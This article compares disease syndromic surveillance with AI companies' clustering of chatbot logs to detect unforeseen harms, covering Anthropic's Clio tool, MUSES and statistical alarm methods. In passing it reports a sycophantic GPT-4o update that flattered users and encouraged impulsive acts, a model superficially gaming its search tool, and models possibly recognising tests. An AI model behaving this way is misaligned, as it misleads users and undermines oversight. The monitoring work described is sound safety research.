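# What disease surveillance can teach AI companies about finding new harms in chatbot logs

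## Two ways of watching a population for trouble

Syndromic surveillance is the monitoring of symptoms and care-seeking in near real time, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis, to spot threats to public health. For example, a health department counts the people who arrive at hospital with a fever or a bad cough and compares the count with the usual number for a day. Companies that run AI chatbots now do something that looks similar. They store users' conversations with the chatbot, use AI to group them by topic, and search the groups for harms that nobody had listed in advance.

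Health departments have worked this way for about thirty years and have learned much about when it fails. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, published its own method only in December 2024. Whether the health departments' experience is useful to AI companies depends on how similar the two methods are.

### Syndromic surveillance

Traditional disease surveillance relies on doctors and laboratories, who must by law report cases of certain diseases to the health authorities but often don't. *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance* (O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of chickenpox, which became a reportable disease in Florida in 2006. Few reports came in, although every practitioner had received guidelines by post.

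Syndromic surveillance uses records that hospitals, family doctors and telephone health lines already keep for their own purposes, so doctors have no extra work. Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019), in *Syndromic surveillance*, define it by its use of routine data on the symptoms and signs that patients and clinicians report, rather than cases that a laboratory or a clinician has confirmed. A syndrome here is a broad category such as "respiratory" or "gastrointestinal" illness. The data arrive quickly but are vague. A rise in "difficulty breathing" may come from a spreading infection or from poor air quality, and someone has to find out which. Some diseases hardly show up at all. People with Legionnaires' disease may complain of a cough, chest pain, a headache or a fever, so the cases are spread across several categories and barely raise the count in any of them.

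New York City set up its first systems in 1995 to catch outbreaks of diarrhoea from contaminated water. *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, describes how staff tracked diarrhoea in nursing homes, stool samples at laboratories and sales at pharmacies. In 1998 the city began monitoring ambulance calls daily. After the attacks of September 2001, it feared a biological attack and started collecting patients' complaints from emergency departments, at first by hand and from that November electronically. Other places set up similar systems. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the demand for early warning to fear of bioterrorism and worry about natural diseases such as West Nile virus and SARS.

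Detecting bioterrorism has turned out to be a small part of the work. Smith and colleagues, who have long experience of the English systems, doubt that many systems could pick up the first few victims of a deliberate release. England has built up its national systems since 1998 and uses them for seasonal influenza, heatwaves and air pollution. During the 2012 London Olympics, it used them largely to reassure the organisers each day that little was happening.

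The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of the country's emergency departments send data to the program, often within 24 hours of a visit, and it receives more than 10.2 million electronic messages a day.

### From the triage desk to the epidemiologist's screen

New York's emergency-department system is a convenient example because *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes its first year step by step. Suppose a man comes into an emergency department one Tuesday evening, short of breath.

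A triage nurse, who decides how urgently each arrival needs care, asks what is wrong and writes a short note, which hospitals call the chief complaint. At the Albuquerque hospital in *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints*, a clerk enters the note into the computer. The clerks have a drop-down menu of complaints but rarely use it, because they find free text more convenient. The entries are terse and irregular. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) gives "headache and pain in rt arm" as a typical entry. The man's entry might read "SOB", for shortness of breath.

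After midnight the hospital puts that entry into a file with every other visit from the past 24 hours. For each visit, the file lists the date and time, the patient's age, sex and home postcode, and the chief complaint. It contains no names, though some hospitals include a record number. On Wednesday morning an analyst at the city's health department collects and checks the files, and calls any hospital whose file hasn't arrived by 10 a.m.

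A computer program then searches each complaint for strings of letters linked to a syndrome, including common misspellings and abbreviations. "SOB" on its own puts the man under "respiratory". Each visit can count towards only one syndrome, so the department gave the program a fixed ranking for mixed complaints. Diarrhoea ranks above fever, for example, so a patient with both counts as a case of diarrhoea. Sneezes and stuffy noses go into a separate category to keep ordinary colds out of the respiratory count. The program discards entries that give no symptom, such as "EVAL". In the first year, about 4% of records were blank or gave no symptom.

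The man's visit is now counted in a daily total. On an average day the 39 hospitals in the system reported 6,780 visits. Software compares the recent proportion of respiratory visits with the proportion in the preceding two weeks, which serves as the baseline, the level expected if nothing unusual is happening. The analysis is ready by about one in the afternoon, and a medical epidemiologist, a doctor who studies how disease moves through populations, reviews it with the analyst.

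If the respiratory count is too high, staff list the patients who account for the rise and read their complaints. Sometimes the program has made a mistake, such as counting "denies fever" as a fever, and staff correct it. They call the hospitals to ask whether anyone there has noticed similar cases. If they are still worried, they send people to read charts and interview patients. This is fairly cheap. The city's syndromic systems together took an analyst two or three hours a day and cost the department about $150,000 a year, not counting research or the hospitals' own expenses.

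### Deployment logs

Deployment logs are the stored records of what users and an AI system said and did after the system's release. For a chatbot, these are mostly conversations. Anthropic examines its logs with Anthropic Insights, a tool first published as Clio, which summarises and groups conversations so that analysts see patterns rather than individual chats. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses AI models to search past conversations for misbehaviour, then groups the findings into themes.

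Companies also test their models before release. They run standard sets of questions and employ people to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming). But somebody has to think of each test. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, write that such methods "can only test for issues we think to look for". *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests cannot anticipate everything that will happen once a large and changing population starts using the model. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* adds that traditional tests do not resemble real use and can contain cues that may let a model recognise that it is being tested.

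An emergent harm is one that appears in real use and that the provider had not defined or tested for beforehand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to withdraw the update.

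The case does not fit the definition perfectly. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged it. But the company had no test for sycophancy among the checks that a new version had to pass. It also found the problem quickly, probably because the change was large and reached so many people at once. A harm that occurred in one conversation in a hundred thousand would have been much harder to notice.

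Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why a provider cannot simply have people read the logs. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. They also share private matters and business secrets that they have an interest in keeping from strangers. The work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. So a model does most of the reading, and analysts mostly see its descriptions of groups of conversations.

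That arrangement makes errors harder to catch than they were in New York, where analysts could always look at the original complaints. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use its tool to ask their own questions, each about roughly 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The company's rules are looser for safety investigations, in which a few authorised employees may read flagged conversations.

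### How the two correspond

Few published works compare disease surveillance with the monitoring of AI systems. The closest, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies methods from epidemiology to a public database of AI incidents, most of which come from news reports. The paper points out that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how often harm occurs from how much people use the system and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. A company's deployment logs contain the conversation whether or not the user complains or a journalist hears of it, so differences in noticing and reporting should be less of a problem there. The parallels below are inferences from how each kind of monitoring works.

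| Role | Disease surveillance | Deployment logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Patient visit | Conversation |
| Grouping | Syndrome | Cluster |
| Denominator | Population at risk | Total usage |
| First warning | Alarm | Flagged cluster |
| Confirmation | Laboratory test | No single equivalent: staff reading conversations, user complaints, evidence from outside the logs |

A cluster is a group of conversations that software has placed together because they are similar. New York's officials listed their syndromes before sorting patients into them, whereas a tool like Anthropic's forms its clusters from the conversations themselves.

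Health departments and AI companies both work with incomplete denominators, because their data leave out part of the population. New York's system covered about three-quarters of the city's emergency visits in its first year, and it missed an outbreak among schoolchildren who had gone to a hospital outside the system. Coverage later rose to about 98%, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. AI companies choose to exclude some conversations. The usage figures that Tamkin and colleagues published leave out business customers, and when OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test a method of predicting model behaviour, it used only those of people whose settings allowed it. Outsiders have less data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) raises the question of how often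 chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them, when Americans come to them for support. It reports no public source with complete data on the number of such conversations or on how many went badly.

The comparison with disease surveillance is weakest when it comes to confirming harm. When diarrhoea and vomiting rose in New York in November 2002, investigators examined stool specimens from 26 people in five outbreaks and found norovirus in 18. Chatbot logs contain nothing that could confirm harm in the same way. Reading a conversation can establish what the chatbot wrote, but not what the user did next, a limit that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* presents a method for detecting risky patterns in a chatbot's replies, and similarly cautions that only separate long-term research could show which patterns go on to hurt people.

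The table leaves out three other differences. People who misuse a chatbot may well try to hide it, whereas a patient has no reason to hide a fever. The chatbot also keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Finally, the company that watches the logs also makes the product, while England's surveillance team belongs to a public health agency and gets its data from health services that treat or advise patients.

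### Alarms and alerts

An alarm is a statistical flag that nobody has assessed yet. It becomes an alert when a person assesses it and judges it important enough to pass on for action.

The distinction comes from the English team's preparations for the 2012 Olympics. The team would test nearly 4,000 series of figures every day, and a list of every statistical rise would have been useless to the officials in charge. Under the process described in the Health Protection Agency's *Syndromic Surveillance Report London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2013), a scientist scored each alarm that had passed an initial filter. If the alarm still seemed to matter, a consultant epidemiologist assessed its importance to public health. The daily bulletin marked statistical rises in amber and those the team considered important in red. Most alarms went no further. *Novel public health risk assessment process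 developed to support syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) reports 122 alerts from 4,118 alarms.

These terms are not standard across the field. New York's officials called a statistically significant rise a "signal", but in the London report a "signal" is any series under test, whether or not it has risen. In Miami, O'Connell and colleagues write of "statistical alerts" that no one has yet examined, which are "alarms" in the London report's terms.

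AI companies have no standard terms for this either, but Anthropic's procedure has the same two stages. A small number of designated staff review any cluster that looks suspicious, and the company takes no automatic action against users based on a cluster alone. The cluster is an alarm before that review and becomes an alert if the reviewers decide that somebody needs to act on it.

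## Finding harms nobody has named yet

A list of syndromes written in advance, like New York's, can miss a threat nobody thought to include. Software that works out its categories from the text can find such threats, but it can still miss something new if it learns only common patterns.

### What a fixed list does to a new threat

In March 2018, more than 90 people in five US states went to emergency departments with unexplained bleeding. The cause was synthetic marijuana laced with brodifacoum, a rat poison. Nobles and colleagues point out that health departments can't define a syndrome in advance for every such event. Existing syndromes can also hide an event if its cases are split among several of them, as happens with Legionnaires' disease, or fall into one that already has many cases.

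A broad category can hide a new illness. Suppose a city records 1,000 respiratory visits a day and a new illness adds 20. That increase would be hard to notice because chance alone often moves a count of that size by 30 or more. If those 20 patients were counted in a separate category that normally had one patient a day, the rise would be obvious.

A health department can add a syndrome later. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, the city's epidemiologists looked through the hospital data, noticed the words "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen" appearing more often, and created a "needs medication" syndrome. But they had to notice the problem before they could create a category to help count it, and the hurricane had given them a reason to look.

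AI companies have the same difficulty with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful interaction. Anthropic encountered it when preparing to monitor Claude's use of computers. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks harmless, so a classifier that judges one interaction at a time has little evidence to tell the two apart. Anthropic therefore had a model summarise the individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, so that patterns across many of them could become visible.

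Fixed categories allow comparison over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for a predefined list of signs that the chatbot might be weakening users' judgement. The signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Because the categories stayed the same, the researchers could check whether a shift to riskier subjects explained the increase. People had shifted to riskier subjects, but the signs also became more common within those subjects. The result may not hold for all conversations, since people who rate replies may differ from people who don't.

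### How Anthropic Insights forms its clusters

Anthropic Insights starts with a sample of conversations, without a list of topics. Tamkin and colleagues usually took the sample at random, but sometimes narrowed it first. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, they had a model pick out conversations that touched on American politics or voting.

The tool then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every conversation. Some facets, such as the number of messages, need only simple arithmetic, while a model has to read the conversation to answer others, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names. In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists' quarrels with England. The tool summarized the request as help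 with multiple-choice questions on the history of the colonies.

Next, the tool turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The embedding software gives texts with similar meanings nearby coordinates, so a request for help "ending a relationship kindly" should land near one about "how to break up with my boyfriend", though they share hardly any words. The tool embeds only the answer to the facet question, not the whole conversation, so the choice of question determines which conversations count as similar. Two chats about tax will land close together if the question is about the topic, but may land far apart if it is about the user's writing style.

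To group the points, the tool uses an old and simple method called k-means. Analysts choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. It is trying to make this total as small as it can:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and c(xᵢ) is the nearest centre. The total is the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings and their nearest centres. Each conversation belongs to exactly one cluster, however badly it fits.

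Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, given that kinds of conversation overlap rather than form neat groups. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because people who knew it could work out how much coordinated misuse they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

A model then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It is given 50 summaries chosen at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. The quiz question went into a cluster titled "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics".

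Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so the tool arranges them in a hierarchy. It divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, and assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best. Then it repeats the process one level up. In the paper's example, 1,000 clusters become 100 and then 10. The broader categories lose much of the detail. At the top level, the quiz question fell under "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development". A philosophical question about what is real and a request for help with an overloaded graphics processor both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

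Analysts can view the result as a map or a tree and colour the clusters by size, growth, or how worrying a model judged the conversations to be. Outside safety investigations, the tool hides very small clusters to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### What the accuracy tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on synthetic conversations because they needed to know the topics in advance. They wrote down 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects within each and write conversations about them in 15 languages, which produced 19,476 chats. The tool summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 categories and had the tool assign each cluster to one. It placed 94% of the chats in the right category, compared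 with 5% for random guessing.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, the figure fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably made both the synthetic chats and the analysis worse. Some categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

Staff also checked the tool's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations in which the user made several requests and the summary left some out. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

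These results are good, but they provide little evidence of how well the tool finds new harms. The synthetic categories averaged almost 1,000 chats each, and the researchers gave the tool the category names before the final step. Finding an unnamed topic with 40 chats is harder. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can group rare or unusual topics badly.

The tests also covered only topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original study did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, so the 94% figure does not support a cluster such as "Assistant flatters the user".

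That gap is serious because the change is often in the chatbot's behaviour. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, its users may well have been asking about the same things as the week before. OpenAI describes another case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 Thinking learned to call its web search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. If a company sorts conversations by what the user wanted, the affected ones will look like any others.

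OpenAI's search of past conversations uses AI judges to find those in which the user's mood gets worse, rather than starting from a topic. The judges also assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. This can turn up behaviour nobody had listed, but because it depends on the user becoming unhappy, it can miss harms such as flattery, which the user may enjoy.

Another option is to change the facet, but its wording needs care. Anthropic had its outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

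The clusters also change between runs on the same data. Anthropic cautions that small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters or lump several small topics together. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but each gets only one description. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for learning what goes on inside each category.

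Instability is a particular problem for anyone looking for new harms. If an analyst runs the tool in May and June and sees an unfamiliar cluster only in June, people may have started doing something new, or the algorithm may have divided the same conversations differently.

### How MUSES looks for what is new

Presyndromic surveillance learns its symptom categories from free text instead of fixing them in advance. The simplest versions flag words that appear more often in recent complaints than in past ones. This catches an unfamiliar drug or disease as soon as nurses start writing its name, but it misses new combinations of ordinary words. It also flags misspellings and odd abbreviations, so most health departments would find it impractical for daily use.

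Nobles and colleagues, two of whom worked at New York's health department, designed a system called MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan) to do better. It uses a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a list of words with a probability for each word. A stomach-illness topic, for instance, gives high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea".

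Nobody tells the software what the topics are. It begins by assigning every word in every complaint to a topic at random, then goes through the words again and again, reassigning them one at a time. The chance that a word w in complaint d goes to topic k is proportional to

φₖ(w) × θ_d(k)

where φₖ(w) is how typical the word is of the topic so far, and θ_d(k) is how much of the complaint already belongs to that topic. If "nausea" often appears beside "vomiting", the two words gradually pull each other into the same topic.

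A topic model normally learns the most common themes, much as Anthropic's tool does. To find new ones, MUSES first learns 25 topics from historical complaints and freezes them. It then learns 25 more from only the most recent complaints, typically those from the past three hours, while keeping the frozen topics in the model. Complaints that mention "cough" with "fever" mostly go to the old topics, which already account for them well. The new topics capture words and combinations that the old ones explain poorly, and the procedure makes them as different from the old ones as possible.

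MUSES then assigns each recent complaint to the topic that fits it best. It counts the patients in every combination of emerging topic, period of one to three hours, hospital (one or all), range of neighbouring age groups, and sex (men, women or both). It scores each combination by how far its count exceeds the number expected from the previous 28 days. MUSES uses age, sex and hospital only for this search, not for learning the topics.

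The search can find very small events. For example, MUSES found a cluster of nine people who had complained after drinking tainted coffee. In a city with thousands of emergency visits a day, nine extra stomach complaints would be easy to miss.

### Two trials with New York's epidemiologists

For the first trial, Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They ran a keyword method on the same data, took the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each, and shuffled them together. Health department staff rated the clusters without knowing which method had produced each one.

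The staff judged 320 of the MUSES clusters to be meaningful, compared with 246 of the keyword clusters. To count as meaningful, a cluster only needed patients who had something real in common. That included car accidents, which a health department can learn about without MUSES. The staff considered only 26 of MUSES's top 200 clusters highly relevant to public health, compared with 17 for the keyword method.

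The trial also gave MUSES an advantage it would not have in daily use. The researchers learned the historical topics from a sample covering all six years, so the topics meant to represent the past also reflected later events. The trial could not show how many outbreaks both methods had missed, because the staff rated only what the methods had reported.

Of those top 200 clusters, 102 were real but of no interest, including 28 of car accidents and eight of drunkenness. The researchers therefore added a way for staff to give the system feedback. When staff mark a cluster to ignore, MUSES adds its topic to the frozen set. Similar complaints then go to that topic, and the search skips it. When staff mark a cluster to monitor, MUSES also freezes its topic but keeps searching it, so fewer patients are enough to bring it up again.

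The second trial tested this on nine months of data from 2016, and this time MUSES learned its historical topics only from the year before. For each day, staff rated the five highest-scoring clusters from each of two versions. One version learned from their ratings, updating every two weeks, and the other did not.

| Clusters reported over nine months | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
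| Highly relevant | 49 | 32 |
| Similar to ones staff had asked to monitor | 18 | 8 |
| Similar to ones staff had dismissed | 3 | 78 |

The fall from 78 to 3 is the clearest result. Ten of the 17 extra relevant clusters were of kinds that staff had already asked to follow, such as carbon monoxide exposure, so the gain was partly in detecting familiar events. But the version with feedback also detected more kinds of event, 24 compared with 18. Only that version detected a group of four children and an adult exposed to lead paint, and six patients with anaemia who had used synthetic marijuana. It missed three kinds that the other version detected, including patients who needed dialysis.

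Feedback also makes it less necessary to choose between fixed and learned categories, because a topic that MUSES discovers one week can become a fixed category the next, with a history that staff can follow. Reviewing the clusters is still laborious. At five a day, staff would have looked at more than 1,300 clusters from the better version to find the 49.

MUSES has trouble with new threats that look like old ones, but it detected COVID-19 when Nobles and colleagues ran it on New York's data from the first wave. They expected many patients with a cough and a fever to be assigned to the historical topics, so they had the software search those as well as the emerging topics. All but one of the 33 strongest clusters came from the emerging topics, and at least 30 of the 33 had to do with COVID. When enough people arrived at one hospital with the same ordinary complaints, the software formed a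 new topic around them.

But nearly all of these clusters date from 18 March or later, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case on 1 March. A smaller outbreak with common symptoms could have gone unnoticed for longer. Nobles and colleagues recommend using MUSES alongside ordinary syndromic surveillance, which is better at tracking familiar illnesses.

### A new harm inside "relationship advice"

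Ordinary clustering describes what is common in a set of conversations, while MUSES looks for what has recently become common. An invented example shows how this difference could affect an AI company.

Suppose a company updates its chatbot. When users paste in messages from a partner and ask whether the partner is cheating, the new version gives the partner a "loyalty score" out of 100 and tells users to leave anyone who scores below 50. The score is worthless, but some people act on it. In the first week, the company samples 100,000 conversations and has a model summarise what each user asked and what the chatbot did. Sixty of the summaries mention a loyalty score.

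K-means puts those 60 summaries in a cluster of 2,000 about relationships, where they make up 3% of the total and sit among summaries about partners, trust and jealousy. They are already close to the cluster's centre, so giving them a centre of their own would barely reduce the total distance between summaries and their centres. The model that writes the cluster's title is given 50 of the summaries. On average, one or two of those will mention a score, and about one time in five none will. The title will probably be something like "Give advice on romantic relationships". A check on the cluster's growth will show an increase from 1,940 conversations to 2,000.

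If the company asked for many more clusters, the loyalty scores might well get their own. But that cluster would be one of thousands, and an analyst looking at it couldn't tell that it hadn't existed a month earlier.

A system built like MUSES would start with topics from the previous few months and keep them fixed. "Partner", "cheating" and "messages" would fit those topics well, but the combination of "loyalty", "score" and "out of 100" would not, so an emerging topic would form around it. If such conversations normally turned up twice a week, 60 would stand out immediately. Where MUSES searches by hospital and age, the company could search by country, language and chatbot version. If all 60 conversations came from the new version, staff would have good reason to look for the cause there.

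This is an inference from how MUSES works. Nobles and colleagues tested it on notes of a few words, but a conversation can run to many pages, so the example uses summaries. The method would also miss a new harm that appeared in familiar words. If the chatbot had begun telling more people to leave their partners, its advice would fit the historical topics. Counting how often it gave that advice would be more useful, but that requires a fixed category. MUSES can show only that something is new, so a person still has to decide whether it is harmful. The loyalty scores, for example, might have turned out to be a party game that everyone took as a joke.

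### Newer ways of tracking change

Recent tools for chat logs mostly follow Anthropic's design. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's counterpart, which adds a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Google has since used this tool on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked its Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, sorted these conversations into about 800 clusters. To pick out the viral trends, they read the descriptions of the recreational clusters and kept those that matched trends they knew of from the press, social media and blogs. This method depends on someone having already written about the trend, so it would not find a harm that nobody outside the company has noticed.

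Work on other kinds of text has gone further in keeping categories from one week to the next, which companies need when they sort customer complaints. *RAILS* (2026) presents a system for support tickets that uses a language model instead of embeddings and k-means-style clustering. The model assigns each ticket a label from a permanent list and adds new labels as needed. The system has replaced a clustering stage in a working product. A similar tool for chatbot logs could flag each new label for investigation, since the model would add one only when no existing label fit.

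*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) keeps its clusters too, but splits them when their contents drift apart and merges those that become nearly identical. After each split, a model writes a short note on what has changed. In the relationship example, a note that some conversations now involved scores would be far more useful than a slightly larger cluster. *EvoTaxo* (2026) does something similar with social media posts. It treats each one, in chronological order, as a proposal to change the existing categories, and acts on proposals that accumulate within a given period.

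Another option is to examine the items that don't fit any cluster. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) looks at news articles that belong to no cluster when they appear, and studies which of them later turn out to be the first members of a new topic. This approach doesn't work with k-means, which assigns every item to a cluster.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) describes the method closest in aim to MUSES. It represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each of a large set of concepts that people can recognise, whereas the individual numbers in an ordinary embedding mean nothing on their own. A researcher can therefore see which concepts are more common in one collection of texts than in another. Jiang, Sun and colleagues used the method to show that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities more often than nine other leading models, and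 to examine how the behaviour of OpenAI's models had changed over time. A company could compare this week's replies with last month's in the same way, which might catch a change in the chatbot's own behaviour that a search by topic would miss.

None of these studies tests whether a comparison with the past finds unlisted harms in chatbot logs sooner than ordinary clustering does. New York's first trial would be a good model for such a test. A company could run both methods on the same logs, shuffle the clusters, and have its safety staff rate them without knowing which method produced each one.

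Using MUSES on chatbot logs would require some record of past conversations, which a company may not have. *Who's in Charge?* used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. But once MUSES has learned from old complaints, it no longer needs them. Its historical topics are lists of words and probabilities, and its baselines are counts, so a company could keep both after deleting the conversations.

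## Telling an unusual rise from normal variation

Once a company has a category worth watching, it can count the conversations in it each week. Suppose the chatbot gives risky medical advice in 40, 42, 38, 41, 39, 43 and 37 conversations over seven weeks, then in 52 in the eighth. Counts like these always vary a little, so someone has to decide whether the rise to 52 is more than normal variation.

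Aberration detection uses statistical methods to flag counts that are too far above the baseline. Each method uses past counts to estimate the next count and how much it might vary by chance, then raises an alarm if the actual count is above a threshold. The methods differ in how far back their data goes and in whether they test each count alone or add up evidence from several.

### C1, C2 and C3

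The simplest methods in wide use come from CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). The first is called C1:

C1 = (y − ȳ) / s

Here y is the latest count, ȳ is the mean of the seven counts just before it, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean. EARS raises an alarm when C1 is above 3.

In the example, the mean of the first seven weeks is 40. The differences from the mean are 0, 2, −2, 1, −1, 3 and −3, and their squares add up to 28. Dividing by six (one less than the number of weeks) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.16. The new count is 12 above the mean, so C1 is 12 / 2.16, or about 5.6, and EARS raises an alarm. Health departments often apply C1 to daily rather than weekly counts, but the arithmetic is the same.

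C1 needs very little past data, which helps when older data are a poor guide to what is normal now. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a Brazilian system that uses EARS methods with baselines of 8 or 12 weeks, because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the longer record.

Because C1's baseline covers only recent weeks, a rise soon becomes part of it. If the count in the example stays at 52, C1 falls to 2.0 in the ninth week and 1.4 in the tenth, and the alarm stops although nothing has improved. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows this problem with real data. C1 raised alarms when contaminated sprouts caused a salmonella outbreak in Germany in 2011, but the outbreak then pushed the threshold so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak immediately afterwards.

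C2 reduces the problem by leaving a gap. It uses the same formula but skips the two most recent counts and takes the seven before them. In the tenth week of the example, C2 would still compare 52 with the original seven weeks and give 5.6. C3 adds up the last three values of C2, after subtracting 1 from each and replacing any negative result with zero:

C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1)

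Here t is the current day or week. C3 raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. Three days in a row with a C2 of 1.8 give a C3 of 2.4, so C3 can catch a modest rise that lasts, even if no single day would trigger a C2 alarm.

All three rely on very few counts. If the counts followed a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, a count would land more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 tests. When the mean and standard deviation have to be estimated from seven counts, this happens about once in 65 tests.

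Rare events cause even more trouble because if a category has been empty for a week, the standard deviation is zero and C2 cannot divide by it. Some systems therefore set a minimum of 0.2, but then a single case counts as five standard deviations above normal. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested simple repairs to C2 by adding artificial one-day rises to real American data. They raised the minimum to 1, lengthened the baseline to 28 days and adjusted for the total number of visits. With the threshold set so that 1% of days triggered an alarm, these changes increased the share of rises that C2 found in emergency departments from 40% to 65%. In military clinics, which see few patients at weekends, they also compared weekdays only with other weekdays, and the share increased from 41% to 82%.

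### Allowing for more users

The alarm at 52 assumes that about as many people used the chatbot in the eighth week as before. If total usage grew by 30% that week, 52 is exactly what one would expect. The adjustment that Tokars and colleagues used shows why:

e₀ = d₀ × Σnᵢ / Σdᵢ

Here e₀ is the expected count and d₀ is total usage in the current week. Σnᵢ is the category's total count over the baseline weeks, and Σdᵢ is total usage over the same weeks. Suppose the company handled a million conversations in each of the first seven weeks and 1.3 million in the eighth. The expected count is 1,300,000 × 280 / 7,000,000 = 52. The chatbot gives risky advice in the same share of conversations as before, although 12 more conversations contain it.

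Total usage can be the wrong denominator. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2005), Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues warn that health departments can be misled by comparing sales of diarrhoea medicine with all pharmacy sales. A sales promotion or the allergy season changes the total, which can hide a real outbreak or suggest a false one.

The same could happen to an AI company. If the extra 300,000 conversations came from people making pictures for a viral trend, few of them would involve medical advice. The expected count would still be about 40, and a count of 52 would be worth investigating. Dividing by health conversations alone would solve that problem but could hide a real increase in harm. If a faulty update made anxious users keep coming back to ask about their symptoms, the number of health conversations would rise along with the harm,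 and the rate might hardly change. It would be sensible to check the count against both the total number of conversations and the number of health conversations.

### Adding up small rises

C1 and C2 test each count separately, so they can miss a harm whose count stays slightly above normal for weeks. Two older methods from factory quality control instead combine evidence from successive counts.

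The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) replaces each count with a blend of new and old:

Y_t = ωX_t + (1 − ω)Y_{t−1}

X_t is the count on day t, Y_t is the smoothed value, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the newest count gets. With ω at 0.4, today's count supplies 40% of the smoothed value, yesterday's 24% and the day before's about 14%. Because smoothing removes some of the random variation, the test divides by a smaller standard deviation:

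T_t = (Y_t − μ) / (σ√(ω / (2 − ω)))

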